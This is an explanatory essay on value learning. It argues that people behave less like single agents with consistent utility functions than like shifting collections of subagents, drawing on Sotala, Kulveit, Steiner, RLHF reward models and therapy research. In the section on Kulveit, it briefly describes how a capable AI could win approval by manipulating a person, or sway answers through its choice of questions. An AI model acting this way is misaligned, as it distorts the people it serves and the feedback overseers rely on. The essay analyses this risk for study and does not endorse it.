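# Humans are not agents: multiagent minds and incoherent values as a problem for value learning

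## What value learning assumes about people

Value learning is an approach to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Designers have the system infer what people value from behaviour, statements or other evidence, and then act on the result, instead of writing down a complete list of human goals themselves. *What is ambitious value learning?* gives the usual reason for this approach: small errors in a hand-written specification can lead to bad results, while machine learning is good at narrowing a vast space of hypotheses to one that fits the data.

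A value learning system needs some idea in advance of what it is looking for. The usual assumption, taken from economics and decision theory, is that each person has one consistent set of preferences, representable by a single number per outcome, and that the person's choices reveal those numbers with some error. Between 2016 and 2019, three writers on AI alignment, Kaj Sotala, Jan Kulveit and Charlie Steiner, questioned this on different grounds. They doubted that a person is one agent, meaning a system usefully described as acting on its beliefs to reach its goals. Sotala and Kulveit see a mind as closer to a collection of subagents, parts with their own goals or beliefs, whose relative influence shifts with the situation.

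How much the assumption matters depends on what the AI is for. An AI that learns to imitate people can at best match them, and it can copy their inconsistencies. "Ambitious" value learning aims to describe what people care about well enough that an AI could serve them better than they could serve themselves. That AI has to distinguish choices that express what a person cares about from mistakes, without labels to show which are which.

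### Preferences and utility functions

In the technical sense, an agent prefers A to B if it ranks A above B. A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when such a function exists, for choices among gambles as well as guaranteed outcomes. In the usual modern statement of their theorem, four conditions are enough to ensure that one exists.

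Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or considers them equally good. Transitivity requires that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Continuity rules out infinitely strong preferences, so if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence requires that a preference between two options stay the same when the same third option is mixed into both, so an agent who prefers A to B also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C.

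An agent who meets all four conditions behaves as if it gave each outcome a number and always took the gamble with the highest probability-weighted average. These numbers rank the outcomes and also measure the relative distances between them. If B is as good as a 70 per cent chance of A and a 30 per cent chance of C, then B's number is seven-tenths of the way up from C's to A's.

Transitivity can fail when different features decide different comparisons, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes. For example, someone who compares three holiday flats in pairs, each time taking the one that wins on at least two of three features, can prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

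| | Size | Quiet | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat A | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Flat B | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| Flat C | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |

Suppose a person choosing between three flats prefers whichever of any two is better on more criteria. A beats B on size and quiet, B beats C on size and light, and C beats A on quiet and light. The person has a booking for flat A and can pay $10 to exchange it whenever they like another flat better. They pay to move from A to C, then from C to B, then from B to A. They now hold the booking they started with and have lost $30, and their preferences give them no reason to stop. Philosophers call this a money pump. A utility function for this person would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which no three numbers satisfy. Few people would repeat the cycle, so the example is better as a test of consistency than as a prediction of behavior.

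The assumption can be defended without requiring people to be consistent. In the discussion under *What is ambitious value learning?*, the essay's author addressed the objection that people violate these conditions and so have no true utility function. The author replied that one could, in theory, rank every possible sequence of actions, take the best, and find a utility function for which that sequence is optimal. A commenter objected that ranking the sequences would itself require hard judgement calls, and that nobody can properly describe the standard by which those calls would be right or wrong.

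### Inferring utilities from choices

Even a person with fixed preferences does not choose the same way every time. Researchers who infer utilities from choices therefore use a formula that allows for error:

P(choose a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(u(a) - u(b))))

When the two utilities are equal, the probability is one half. A gap of 1 raises it to about 73 per cent, a gap of 2 to 88 and a gap of 3 to 95. If someone chooses a over b in 73 trials out of 100, a learner therefore infers that a is about one unit better. Economists call this the binary logit model, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, and machine learning researchers call it the Bradley-Terry model. Many versions multiply the gap by a "rationality parameter", β. At β = 0 the person is equally likely to pick either option, and as β grows the person almost never picks the worse one.

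Inverse reinforcement learning commonly uses this formula. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer supplies a reward and the machine learns what to do. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the reward a person is pursuing from their choices. The formula also underlies the reward models used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for training language models. Annotators choose the better of two answers to the same prompt, and a neural network learns to score answers so that the formula predicts those choices.

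Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that one equation covers both comparisons and demonstrations. They treat the person as choosing each option with probability proportional to exp(β × reward). In a comparison the options are the two shown, and in a demonstration they are every course of action open to the person. The three also modelled other behaviour this way, including switching a robot off, which they read as a choice between stopping it and letting it carry on. Some early work on inverse reinforcement learning used no probabilities and required only that the demonstrated behaviour score at least as well as any alternative.

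The formula includes only utilities and random error. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) similarly describes inverse reinforcement learning as treating behaviour as optimal for some hidden reward, plus decision noise. If the person with the three flats faces each pair equally often and always chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, the best-fitting utilities are equal. The formula then predicts a coin toss for every pair, so it treats a perfectly regular pattern of choice as random error.

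Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, objected to the noise assumption because human errors are often systematic. They kept the formula but let β vary. A language model estimates how likely each annotation is to reflect a cognitive bias, and suspect annotations get a lower β, so they count for less. In a test with simulated annotators who favoured the biased answer three times out of four, models trained with this adjustment chose the unbiased answer more often than models trained without it. But the paper explicitly assumes that people have true preferences which bias obscures, and while that is reasonable for a probability puzzle with one right answer, it is much less obvious for someone who wants two incompatible things.

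The formula covers less of the training of current models than it did when ChatGPT appeared in 2022. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook last updated in September 2026, still presents it as the canonical basis for a reward model. But RLHF, once the central step, is now used alongside imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics. Often, a person no longer judges the answers either. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a language model guided by written principles picks the better answer and training then proceeds as before, so the formula is fitted to that model's choices.

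The Chinese developer DeepSeek went further and dropped conventional reward models for tasks that are hard to check, according to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The model under training grades answers itself using written rubrics, and DeepSeek needed only a small set of human annotations. It is unclear how typical this is, because the leading developers do not publish their full training methods. Reinforcement learning still needs a score for each answer, but it is getting harder to interpret that score as a person's utility. Even for conventional reward models, Lambert cautions that measured preferences may not be transitive and that annotators' preferences can shift as they work through a long series of examples.

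### Sotala's case against preference

Inconsistency is the best-known objection to utility functions as a description of people, but Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, called it "far from being the most serious problem". He saw a more serious problem in the concept of preference itself. In the standard theory, a preference is a function that takes the state of the person and the world and returns a decision, with everything in between treated as a black box. This has worked well for economists, who can model behaviour without knowing the reasons for it, but an AI that is supposed to serve people's values needs to know those reasons.

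They matter, for example, when a person's desires conflict. A drug addict may desire the drug and also desire not to desire it, and a record of purchases shows only the first desire. Sotala's other example is "Less Is More", a task psychologists use to measure self-control in children. A child sees one tray with five treats and another with two, and knows that they will get the treats from the tray they do *not* point at. Three-year-olds frequently point at the five anyway and get two. Their choices alone would suggest that they prefer fewer treats. The noisy formula could account for an occasional slip, but it would treat a mistake repeated in the same direction as a preference. (Sotala presumed that the children were unhappy with the result; the researchers had not reported the children's reactions.) MIRI's *New paper*, a summary for general readers, gives the more everyday example of a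 student torn over whether to study for an exam, who may not decide by comparing two numbers.

The black box also hides the difference between wanting and liking. Sotala drew on the neuroscientist Kent Berridge, who found that the two depend on distinct neural processes. Some interventions suppress one without affecting the other. Sotala wrote that, intuitively, things a person both wants and likes should count for more than things the person only wants, but a choice does not show whether the person also likes what they chose.

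Sotala's remaining objections are that a bare preference doesn't explain how values change and gives no guidance when the world changes. American law once held that a landowner controlled everything above the land, "to an indefinite extent, upwards". After aircraft arrived, Congress declared the airways public. The Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946, because otherwise every transcontinental flight would have exposed its operator to countless trespass suits. He thought the narrower concept of ownership took little from landowners and made a new kind of travel possible. Someone who knew only that people preferred unlimited ownership could not have worked that out.

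These objections are not equally strong, as Sotala's treatment of a rival proposal shows. Eren Sezener had identified a person's values with a reward function, to be inferred from the person's actions. In an earlier blog post, *Desiderata for a model of human values*, Sotala criticized the proposal for treating that function as unchanging. By 2016 he granted that it could in principle represent changing values, because it may attach different rewards to the same observation at different times. The problem was finding the right function among all possible programs. So a utility function can describe changing values and still be useless for predicting how they will change. Sotala conceded less about internal conflict. A single reward function seemed to him to exclude it, although he allowed that the right model of the agent might include it.

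### Values as concepts with feeling attached

Sotala's alternative starts from a distinction within reinforcement learning. Reward is what the learner receives at a given moment. The value of a state is the total reward the learner can expect from there onwards, given how it will act:

V(s) = expected value of (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ...), starting from state s

The factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Reaching the door of a restaurant doesn't feed a hungry person, but it has a high value for them because food reliably follows.

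Sotala proposed that the brain computes something like this function and stores it, at least partly, as feeling. People form concepts that group situations in which they have received rewards. The concepts take on a positive or negative feeling, which psychologists call affect, and people come to value them for their own sake. He defines a person's values as these concepts.

Sotala's evidence is suggestive and comes from varied sources. Someone assaulted on a particular street may later feel fear at the thought of walking there. A person afraid of snakes may turn down trips to the zoo, then grow anxious about any occasion where someone might invite them to one. He compared this spread of fear to a learning algorithm that passes the value of a state back to the states that precede it. Feeling also varies with the body's needs, as a value function should. Rats usually dislike intensely salty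 tastes, but rats short of salt both want and like them. An AI system that DeepMind trained on Atari games was found to represent *Space Invaders* screens of similar value close together, even when the screens looked different.

This reverses the order of work in value learning. The AI would first map what a person finds rewarding, from food and pain to emotions and moral intuitions. Next it would map the person's concepts and the feelings attached to them, and only then use this model of the person to calculate how they rank outcomes. For a new situation, it could estimate how rewarding the person would find living in it, and so how much they would come to value it.

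Sotala acknowledged that the framework was not yet specific enough to make new predictions, and that it would not have predicted the known result that less emotional people tend to give more "utilitarian" answers to moral dilemmas. He also tied values mainly to liking based on an intuition, which he called a preliminary conjecture, and accepted that wanting might carry part of the value function too.

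The largest gap in Sotala's definition was in the area where he had first criticised preference. The definition can describe an addict's wish to quit as a bad feeling around the concept of being a drug user. But Sotala admitted that the framework "does not fully explain" internal conflict or actions that go against a person's higher-order desires, such as the addict still taking the drug. He thought it needed to be combined with models of separate mental modules, some geared towards short-term reward and others towards long-term reward. Addiction would then be a case of the short-term modules overpowering the rest.

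He took up that subject in "Multiagent Models of Mind", a sequence of posts he began on the forum LessWrong in January 2019. The sequence is mostly about psychology and has little to do with AI. In *Sequence introduction* he discusses the habit of treating people as agents with beliefs and goals, and calls agency in this use a "leaky abstraction", a term from programming. An abstraction lets people ignore the details of a thing, and it leaks when those details produce behaviour that the abstraction fails to predict. For example, a programmer can treat a file on a distant server as if it were on the local disk, but this stops working if the connection drops.

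Sotala was criticizing writing about human rationality, including the foundational posts of LessWrong. He argued that writers who treat people as goal-directed agents will naturally look for irrationality in cognitive biases, but he had come to think that understanding biases does not make people substantially more effective. The noisy-choice formula also treats a person as an agent plus deviations, though he did not discuss it there. He also thought it was not enough to know that the agent abstraction sometimes fails. Doing better requires a model of the underlying details, by which he meant subagents.

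## How a mind made of subagents produces behaviour

Sotala based his model of subagents mainly on neuroscience and psychotherapy, and to a lesser extent on writing about meditation. He used neuroscience to explain how parts of the brain share information and compete for control, and a therapy called Internal Family Systems (IFS) to explain what the parts do and why they interfere with each other. He also quoted *The Society of Mind* by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who described a mind as a collection of "agencies" that can influence one another only indirectly.

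### The shared workspace

According to global workspace theory, an influential account of consciousness, the brain has many specialized systems working at once and a "workspace" that links them. A person is conscious of whatever is in the workspace. It holds very little, but every system connected to it can respond to its contents. In *My current take on Internal Family Systems "parts"* (2022), Sotala gives the example of someone concentrating on a task when a sudden noise occurs. A region that has been monitoring sounds all along pushes the noise into the workspace, displacing what was there, and the person becomes aware of the noise.

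Sotala had turned this theory into a simple voting procedure in *Building up to an Internal Family Systems model*, a January 2019 post about an imaginary robot. The robot's subagents submit items to its workspace, such as a feeling of fear or an intention to make breakfast. Each submission counts as a vote for that item. At each step the robot draws one item at random, and an item with twice as many votes is twice as likely to be drawn.

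With two items, a single draw gives the same odds as the noisy-choice formula if each item's utility is the logarithm of its votes, so the randomness is not new. The difference is that the votes change with the situation. For example, a subagent associated with fear has more votes the more strongly something activates it.

An intention also has to stay in the workspace for several steps before the robot acts on it, which makes it easier to stop an action than to carry one out. If an intention has to win three draws in a row, one with 70 per cent of the votes will win any given three draws about 34 per cent of the time, and one with 30 per cent will do so less than 3 per cent of the time. A subagent can therefore block an action by voting for almost anything else. Sotala thought this might feel like repeatedly forgetting to do something, or like a mysterious lack of interest in a plan that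 sounds good.

The robot's subagents can observe only what appears in the workspace, not one another directly. One of them keeps a running account of what the robot did and why. Because it can't tell which subagent produced which intention, it attributes them all to a single agent. If people work in a similar way, feeling like one agent is weak evidence of being one.

### Bids for action

In March 2019 Sotala added a model of physical action, in *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*. Different brain systems can issue conflicting commands to the same muscles, and only one command can take effect at a time. Neuroscientists think the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, settle the conflict. In the version Sotala used, from Peter Redgrave and other neuroscientists, each system sends the basal ganglia "bids" for or against an action. A strong bid causes the basal ganglia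 to inhibit competing systems, which keeps weakening their bids until one action is far enough ahead to be carried out.

His example is a diner in a restaurant in Jurassic Park. During the meal the hunger system's bids win, and the resulting inhibition keeps the threat system from making the diner jump up and run for no reason. Then two velociraptors charge in through the window. The threat system bids strongly for running away, the basal ganglia begin to inhibit the hunger system instead, and the diner runs. (The velociraptor is faster, and its own hunger system soon wins control.)

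Bids also carry different weights. In Sotala's account, a bid's strength reflects the probability a subsystem assigns to the action being the best one. Its weight reflects how much that subsystem's concern matters in the situation, so immediate survival usually counts for more than creative exploration. Learning adjusts the weights, giving a subagent more influence when its bids lead to reward and perhaps also when its predictions are accurate.

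Sotala compared the result to an expected utility calculation, with the bids as probabilities and the weights as utilities. The weights depend on the situation, so the same person can rank the same two actions differently when frightened and when calm. Fixed weights would more or less bring back the single utility function he had set out to replace, because the weighted totals would rank every action. He also supposed that evolution and culture had shaped the weighting to promote genetic fitness on average, which is not the same as what a person cares about.

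### Planners, protectors and exiles

Sotala had more trouble accepting IFS, which the therapist Richard Schwartz developed. He twice looked it up on Wikipedia and dismissed it as nonsense. He changed his mind after practising similar techniques and having experiences that IFS seemed to predict. He wrote the robot story to show that a sensible engineer might arrive at something like it.

The robot learns by trial and error, which is dangerous if some errors could destroy it. It therefore keeps a permanent memory of each catastrophe and the moments before it, and learns to fear anything that resembles them. In IFS, the parts that hold such memories are called "exiles". The memories come from events that the person could not cope with at the time, which may include childhood upsets that look trivial to an adult.

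Fear often comes too late to be useful, so the robot also has "managers", which learn what tends to set off the fear and block actions that lead to it. "Firefighters" take over once the fear has started and do whatever makes it stop. IFS groups managers and firefighters together as protectors. For example, a person with painful memories of romantic rejection may have a manager that keeps them from asking anyone out, and a firefighter that makes them drink if they are rejected again.

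A default planner makes ordinary decisions by picking whichever action it expects to bring the most reward. It has few votes, and any protector can overrule it. This keeps the robot safe as long as its fears are accurate, but protectors respond to fear whether or not there is real danger. A manager may even stop the robot from thinking about a frightening subject, which prevents the robot from finding out that the subject is harmless.

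Protectors can also cause problems that lead to more protectors. Sotala's invented example is Eric, who grows up in a home where disagreeing with people is unsafe. He develops a protector that makes him agree to whatever anyone asks. As an adult he says yes to so many things that he has no time for his own needs, but saying no still feels dangerous. A new protector keeps him away from situations where people might ask him for something, but some requests still reach him, and he agrees to them. Eventually another protector produces exhaustion and depression, which give him a socially acceptable reason for not doing what he promised, and people learn not to ask him for anything important.

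Each addition is a reasonable response to the trouble caused by the previous one. The planner might have found a better solution, such as learning to refuse politely, but it has no direct access to the protectors' goals, and waiting for it to find one could be risky. Sotala thought that most people accumulate a few layers and get by with some minor neuroses. In very stressful surroundings, or when circumstances change, the layers can start triggering each other and leave almost no room for planning.

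A protector can win while being less sure than the planner, as some made-up numbers illustrate. Suppose a colleague asks Eric for a favour. His planner bids 0.7 for saying no, with a weight of 1. His oldest protector bids 0.4 against saying no, with a weight of 3. The totals are 0.7 for and 1.2 against, so Eric says yes. He would say no if the protector's weight fell below 1.75. At a weight of 1, for example, its total would be only 0.4. If the weight stayed at 3, the protector's bid would have to fall below about 0.23 for him to say no. If the mind instead chose at random in proportion to the totals, as in the robot story, lowering the weight from 3 to 1 would raise the chance of saying no from 37 per cent to 64 per cent.

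The therapy aims at this kind of change by having a patient recall the original memories in detail and compare them with the present, in which nobody will punish them for refusing a favour. Sotala argues that bringing a memory into the workspace lets systems that have since learned more accurate information revise it. He saw talking to a trusted friend as an everyday version of the same process.

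### Akrasia as disagreement

Sotala used "coherence" here to mean something looser than having preferences that satisfy the axioms of decision theory. A person is coherent, roughly, if they switch to a better strategy once they become aware of it. He needed to explain how subagents could together produce even this kind of coherence, given that many ways of combining preferences produce inconsistent rankings.

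People often fix incoherent behaviour once they notice it, which leaves little to explain. Someone who learns that they could finish their chores faster in a different order will usually change the order. Some experiments that reveal inconsistent answers depend on showing each wording of a question to a different group, because people who see both wordings tend to notice the conflict. It is harder to explain why someone sees that their behaviour makes no sense and carries on anyway.

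Sotala proposed that people can change a behaviour when three conditions hold. The mind as a whole must assign a high enough probability to the new behaviour being better. No heavily weighted subagent, such as a protector, can be blocking it. And the person must have enough slack in their life to try new behaviours.

Philosophers call acting against one's better judgement akrasia. Sotala described it as disagreement between subagents. One of his examples is his habit of looking at his phone when bored. He believes that letting his mind wander would be better for him, but every glance at the phone brings a small reward and strengthens the habit. On his account, some subsystems predict that stopping would be better and others do not, so it is wrong to say that he knows he should stop.

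This explains why willpower is often indirect. In a passage Sotala quotes, Minsky kept himself awake to work on a problem by imagining that a rival, Professor Challenger, was about to solve it. In Minsky's terms, the agency for Work used Anger to stop Sleep. He thought evolution had removed more direct controls because a species that could switch off hunger or pain would soon die out. In Sotala's view, picturing the benefits of exercise works similarly, by activating health-related subsystems and adding their bids.

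The account could easily become circular, because any failure to change can be taken as evidence that some subsystem was unconvinced. Sotala partly avoided this by predicting when change should be hard. People should find it difficult to give up a behaviour when they have experienced its benefits but have only read about those of the alternative, as when they enjoy tasty food and have read studies of its effects on long-term health. Distant rewards should motivate less than immediate ones, because they may never arrive. A phone should be especially hard to put down if it is usually a waste of time but occasionally turns up something wonderful, or if it offers an escape from unpleasant thoughts. Psychologists could test these predictions, but a theory of a single learner that discounts uncertain and delayed rewards would make many of the same ones.

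Sotala's idea of coherence has a related problem. If a protector blocks an action because it expects the action to lead to disaster, he counts the system as coherent even though the person feels that they are failing. By that standard, Eric may count as coherent while his life gets worse.

### Evidence from research on habits

The best scientific support for separate controllers comes from research on habits. In goal-directed control, a person or animal predicts the outcomes of different actions and chooses based on how much it values each outcome. In habitual control, a cue triggers a learned response. A standard way to tell the two apart is to make the outcome less valuable. If a rat keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants, it is acting out of habit.

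In a 2010 review of this research, quoted in *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*, Redgrave and colleagues wrote that long training gradually shifts control from goals to habits, and that predictable tasks and stress also favour habits. Rats under chronic stress become insensitive to changes in the value of an outcome. The two kinds of control can also share a task. An experienced driver steers and changes gear by habit while talking. If a pedestrian steps into the road, goal-directed control takes over again, but with a delay that makes phone calls while driving dangerous.

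In a computational model by Nathaniel Daw and colleagues, the brain tracks how uncertain each system's predictions are, and the more reliable system controls behaviour. Sotala took this as a sign that some higher-level learning process might adjust the weights of subagents in general. The model is good evidence that control shifts with circumstances, but it describes two ways of learning the same task, which is very different from a mind full of protectors, each with its own history.

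The effect of long training is also less certain in people than in rats. In 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five experiments in which overtraining failed to induce habits in people. People do have habits, and laboratory training is brief compared with years of checking a phone. Still, Sotala's explanation of how a new habit takes over relies on repetition giving it more weight until it no longer needs the planner's support, and the experiments are a reason to be cautious about basing that step on animal research.

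### Evidence from the therapy

In 2019, Sotala warned that there was "conspicuously little peer-reviewed evidence" for Internal Family Systems (IFS) apart from a few pilot studies. He used it because it had helped him and people he knew, and because it made sense of behaviour he had found puzzling. More studies have appeared since, but most are small.

In *A pilot study of an online group-based Internal Family Systems intervention*, Ally, Tobiasz-Veltz and colleagues (2025) gave the therapy to ten adults with both post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and a substance use disorder to test whether it was practical and acceptable. *Mechanistic targets of Internal Family Systems* (Ally, Tobiasz Veltz and colleagues, November 2026), by many of the same researchers, studied 30 patients with PTSD in a 16-week online group programme that also included individual sessions. Of these, 24 completed the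 study. Their symptoms eased, they became less self-critical, and they reported more self-compassion. Patients with larger gains in self-compassion and in the ability to step back from their thoughts tended to improve more.

This later study only compared patients before and after treatment, so some of the improvement could reflect the passage of time or the attention of therapists and other group members. An earlier trial randomly assigned 60 patients to the programme or to an active comparison treatment, but it aimed to establish feasibility and preliminary efficacy. Ally and colleagues still look ahead to larger randomized trials.

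In April 2024, 45,764 therapists on Psychology Today's website mentioned using Internal Family Systems (IFS) therapy, according to *Internal Family Systems*, a critical article on its popularity from the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy. The article also gives anecdotal reports of therapists using IFS for problems that no trial had covered.

Even strong results would not settle whether the parts exist. The questionnaires in the 2026 study measured things such as symptoms, shame and self-compassion, which could improve for reasons unrelated to parts. A patient may benefit from imagining a frightened six-year-old and treating the child kindly even if no part of their mind corresponds to that child. Ally and colleagues describe mindfulness and compassion-based treatments, which need no theory of parts, as viable options for PTSD.

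### Are the subagents real?

In comments on LessWrong, PJ Eby, who works with clients on changing their behaviour, argued at length against Sotala's use of IFS. Eby thought that dividing a person into many smaller persons explained very little, because each of them still had to want things and pursue them. His simpler account was that some experiences are so painful that people learn to avoid even the possibility of them. Denial, distraction and unrealistic goals, such as being too perfect for anyone to reject, bring relief, so people repeat them. The resulting habits may contradict each other because this kind of learning doesn't require them to be consistent.

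Eby also argued that talk of agents encourages bad predictions. Someone who hears that a thermostat "wants" a certain temperature may expect it to be more flexible and strategic than it is. Worse, any behaviour can be explained by supposing a part that wants it, so the theory rules out too little. It can also be hard to question the framework without being drawn into it. When the journalist Jess McAllen told Schwartz of being sceptical about IFS, he asked McAllen to focus on the scepticism, and the interview turned into a therapy session (McAllen, 2025, *The Rapid and Dubious Rise of the Internet's New Favorite Therapy*).

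Sotala replied in October 2019. He agreed that it was implausible for every pattern of behaviour to have its own dedicated machinery, and said he would no longer describe the subagents as doing the learning themselves. But he saw no deep difference between an agent and a set of rules. A manager that watches for threats could also be described as a stored rule linking certain cues to a certain response. He kept the agent description because it is often easier to reason with. A parliament can count as a single agent with a voting procedure, but predicting its votes requires knowing about the members and their deals.

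In the robot story, for example, the planner might want to cook dinner while a curious subagent wants to touch the hot stove. A manager that wants to prevent burns may learn to vote for dinner, because this keeps the stove out of the workspace. It is natural to call the manager and the planner allies, and doing so helps us correctly predict how the manager will vote next time, though the alliance is only a pattern of voting that worked and became more common.

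Another reader of the sequence suggested that subagents might not be basic. The brain could instead run one general process that pursues goals and avoids expected suffering, and a person would seem to contain several agents when the goals and expectations conflicted. Sotala found this "very plausible". He had already described competing habits as separate subagents while assuming that a single learning system produced them. But he didn't know how to test this view against his own, so he left that part of the model undefined.

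By 2022, Sotala described parts as clusters of beliefs, emotions and values that become active at different times. He still thought real processes in the brain lay behind them, but not "full-blown subminds". He illustrated this with a case from the IFS literature, a patient whose "confuser" part distracted them from unpleasant thoughts. In his interpretation, the patient had once happened to become confused while upset, perhaps at the age of six, and the brain learned to repeat the confusion because it brought relief. The brain may also have stored other feelings from that time, so a therapist who talks to the confuser is in a sense talking to a six-year-old. Sotala added that the method works better if people treat the parts as though they were real selves.

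Which description is right may matter little for predicting behaviour, since in both a person's priorities depend on what the situation activates. It matters more for an AI that is supposed to serve the person. The confuser might have interests that deserve some weight if it is a small agent, but if it is an old rule for relieving discomfort, the patient may be better off without it.

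## What goes wrong when an AI infers preferences from a divided person

A hypothetical person has a few free minutes several times a day and either looks at their phone or rests. They choose the phone 30 per cent of the time when calm and 80 per cent when stressed. The noisy-choice formula converts each percentage into a utility gap, which is positive when the phone has the higher utility.

| Observations | Chooses the phone | Inferred gap |
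|---|---|---|
| Calm moments only | 30% | -0.85 |
| Stressed moments only | 80% | +1.39 |
| Half calm, half stressed | 55% | +0.20 |
| 90% stressed | 75% | +1.10 |

The pooled figure of +0.20 indicates a slight preference for the phone, which is wrong for both states. The sign also depends on the mix of data, since the AI concludes that the person prefers the phone only if stressed moments make up more than 40 per cent of it. Whoever controls the person's situation can therefore change the inferred preference without changing the learning method. An app could do this by sending alarming notifications.

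The AI could record the person's state and keep two separate estimates of their preferences. This avoids the misleading average, but the person's choices don't show which estimate the AI should act on.

### Kulveit's four kinds of alignment

Sotala's subagents, with their shifting weights, could easily produce such a person. Jan Kulveit's *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* (December 2018) had already discussed what this kind of mind would mean for value learning. Kulveit started from predictive processing, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and tries to reduce its errors. Active inference extends this theory by adding that the brain also acts to make its predictions come true. Kulveit suggested that many motivations work this way. One subsystem might "predict" a full stomach and another a secure social position, and each creates a need to act when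 its prediction isn't met.

In this model, beliefs are hard to separate from motivations. Someone who strongly expects to fail may act in ways that cause the failure, because failing makes the prediction correct. An AI that inferred goals from actions could conclude that they wanted to fail.

Competition between subagents causes a different problem. Kulveit compared it to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. If two subagents are stuck in mutual defection, an AI that treats them as one agent sees the same outcome chosen repeatedly and infers that the person prefers it, although both subagents would prefer mutual cooperation. Kulveit expected people to look most like utility maximizers in narrow domains, such as trading stocks for money. When they weigh money against free time or friendship, many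 accept very different exchange rates in different situations.

He distinguished four things that "alignment" with such a person could mean. An AI could rely on the person's approval without asking any questions. It would then learn only the outcome of the internal conflict, and a very capable AI might get approval by manipulating the person.

An AI could also ask the person about their preferences. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, for example, a machine helps a person towards a goal that only the person knows, and can ask them about it. But different questions can draw answers from different subagents. The person with the phone might give conflicting answers to "Do you need a break from all this?" and "Do you want to be less tired tomorrow?", so the AI could influence the answer through its choice of question. Kulveit added that an AI could do much the same without explicit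 queries, by acting in ways that provoke feedback from one part of the mind.

A third approach is to model the whole mind, including how it settles its conflicts, perhaps with a large neural network trained on human data. Problems arise when developers make the model more capable than the person. Some subagents may gain more from the extra capacity than others, and even if they all gain equally, their conflicts may settle differently. The model's decisions could then drift from anything the real person would choose.

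Finally, developers could define alignment indirectly, as the AI trying to do what the person wants. This leaves the AI to work out what "the person" refers to. Kulveit thought the AI might end up aligned with one part of the mind in a self-consistent way, but he saw no guarantee that only one part would allow this. He was also unsure how anyone could check that an AI had this property.

Kulveit called his model of the mind a best guess and said he had no formal training in neuroscience. A commenter on the post agreed that inferring values was a serious problem but did not think predictive processing added anything new. Even in standard decision theory, different combinations of probabilities and utilities can represent the same preferences, so beliefs and desires are already hard to separate. The commenter also argued that some versions of active inference reproduce expected utility maximization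 exactly, while others wrongly predict that people avoid novelty.

Kulveit replied that the older ambiguity was much more limited. He gave a confidence of 0.6 to active inference as a basic design of the mind, and 0.8 to the link he drew between it and theories of competing subagents. The commenter seems right that predictive processing is a poor foundation for most of the argument. The problems with questions and with stuck conflicts require only subagents whose influence varies, which Sotala's model already has. The example of the person who expects to fail depends more on active inference.

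### Steiner's thermostat

Charlie Steiner's 2019 argument does not depend on subagents. His example is a thermostat that turns on a furnace when the temperature falls below a set point. In an ordinary house, it is convenient to say that the thermostat wants the house to be at that temperature. But if someone blocks the vents to the upper floor, the thermostat does nothing to unblock them, and behaves as if it wanted only the lower floor to be warm. A description that covers both cases would be about voltages, leaving no reason to talk about wanting.

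Steiner gave three descriptions of his own behavior. In the environment in which humans evolved, he would have behaved as if he wanted fresh fruit and vegetables. He eats Doritos when they are available, so it is more accurate to say that he wants things that taste good. If someone pumped heroin into his brain, he would behave as if he wanted more heroin, and predicting that takes anatomy and chemistry. Each description covers more environments than the last and treats him less like an agent. Steiner denied that any of them gives his true values. An AI told to assume that people are agents and infer their values would therefore get different answers at different levels of description. He suggested that the AI might have to learn from people how they model one another.

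A commenter objected that anyone who builds an AI wants something from it, so the discussion already assumes that people want things. It is also hard to call an AI's behaviour "bad" without referring to what somebody wants. Describing people by their goals can also be very efficient. Someone who knows that Garry Kasparov wants to win can predict that he will beat a random chess player, even if they cannot predict his moves.

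Steiner answered that people do want things, in the ordinary sense that it is useful to describe them that way. He denied only that there is one privileged way to infer a person's wants from their physical state. The commenter largely agreed that there isn't one, at least without much more work in psychology or philosophy. The objection shows that an AI's designers need the idea of wanting, but they still have to choose a description when several fit, and that choice affects what the AI does.

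In a later post, *The AI is the model*, Steiner argued that values may not be separable from the rest of the AI. To understand that he wants to go to the gym, an AI needs suitably abstract concepts of "go" and "gym" as well as of him. A utility function that captured all his wants would have to rank entire histories of the world, and so would be too large to construct. The part of the AI that makes plans would instead have to keep using its model of people.

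### One behaviour, many explanations

Even if an AI could separate values from planning, behaviour alone would not tell it how. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed this for an AI that already knows what a person would do in every situation. They described the person with a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a "planner" p, which includes all their biases and turns R into behaviour π:

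p(R) = π

The AI can observe only π, and for any reward function at all, some planner produces that behaviour. Three pairs fit trivially:

- A perfect planner fits if the reward is 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for everything else. The person then never makes a mistake.
- An anti-rational planner, which always picks the worst option, fits if that reward has the opposite sign. Everything the person does is then a mistake.
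- An indifferent planner, which behaves the same way whatever the reward, fits if the reward is always zero. The person then wants nothing.

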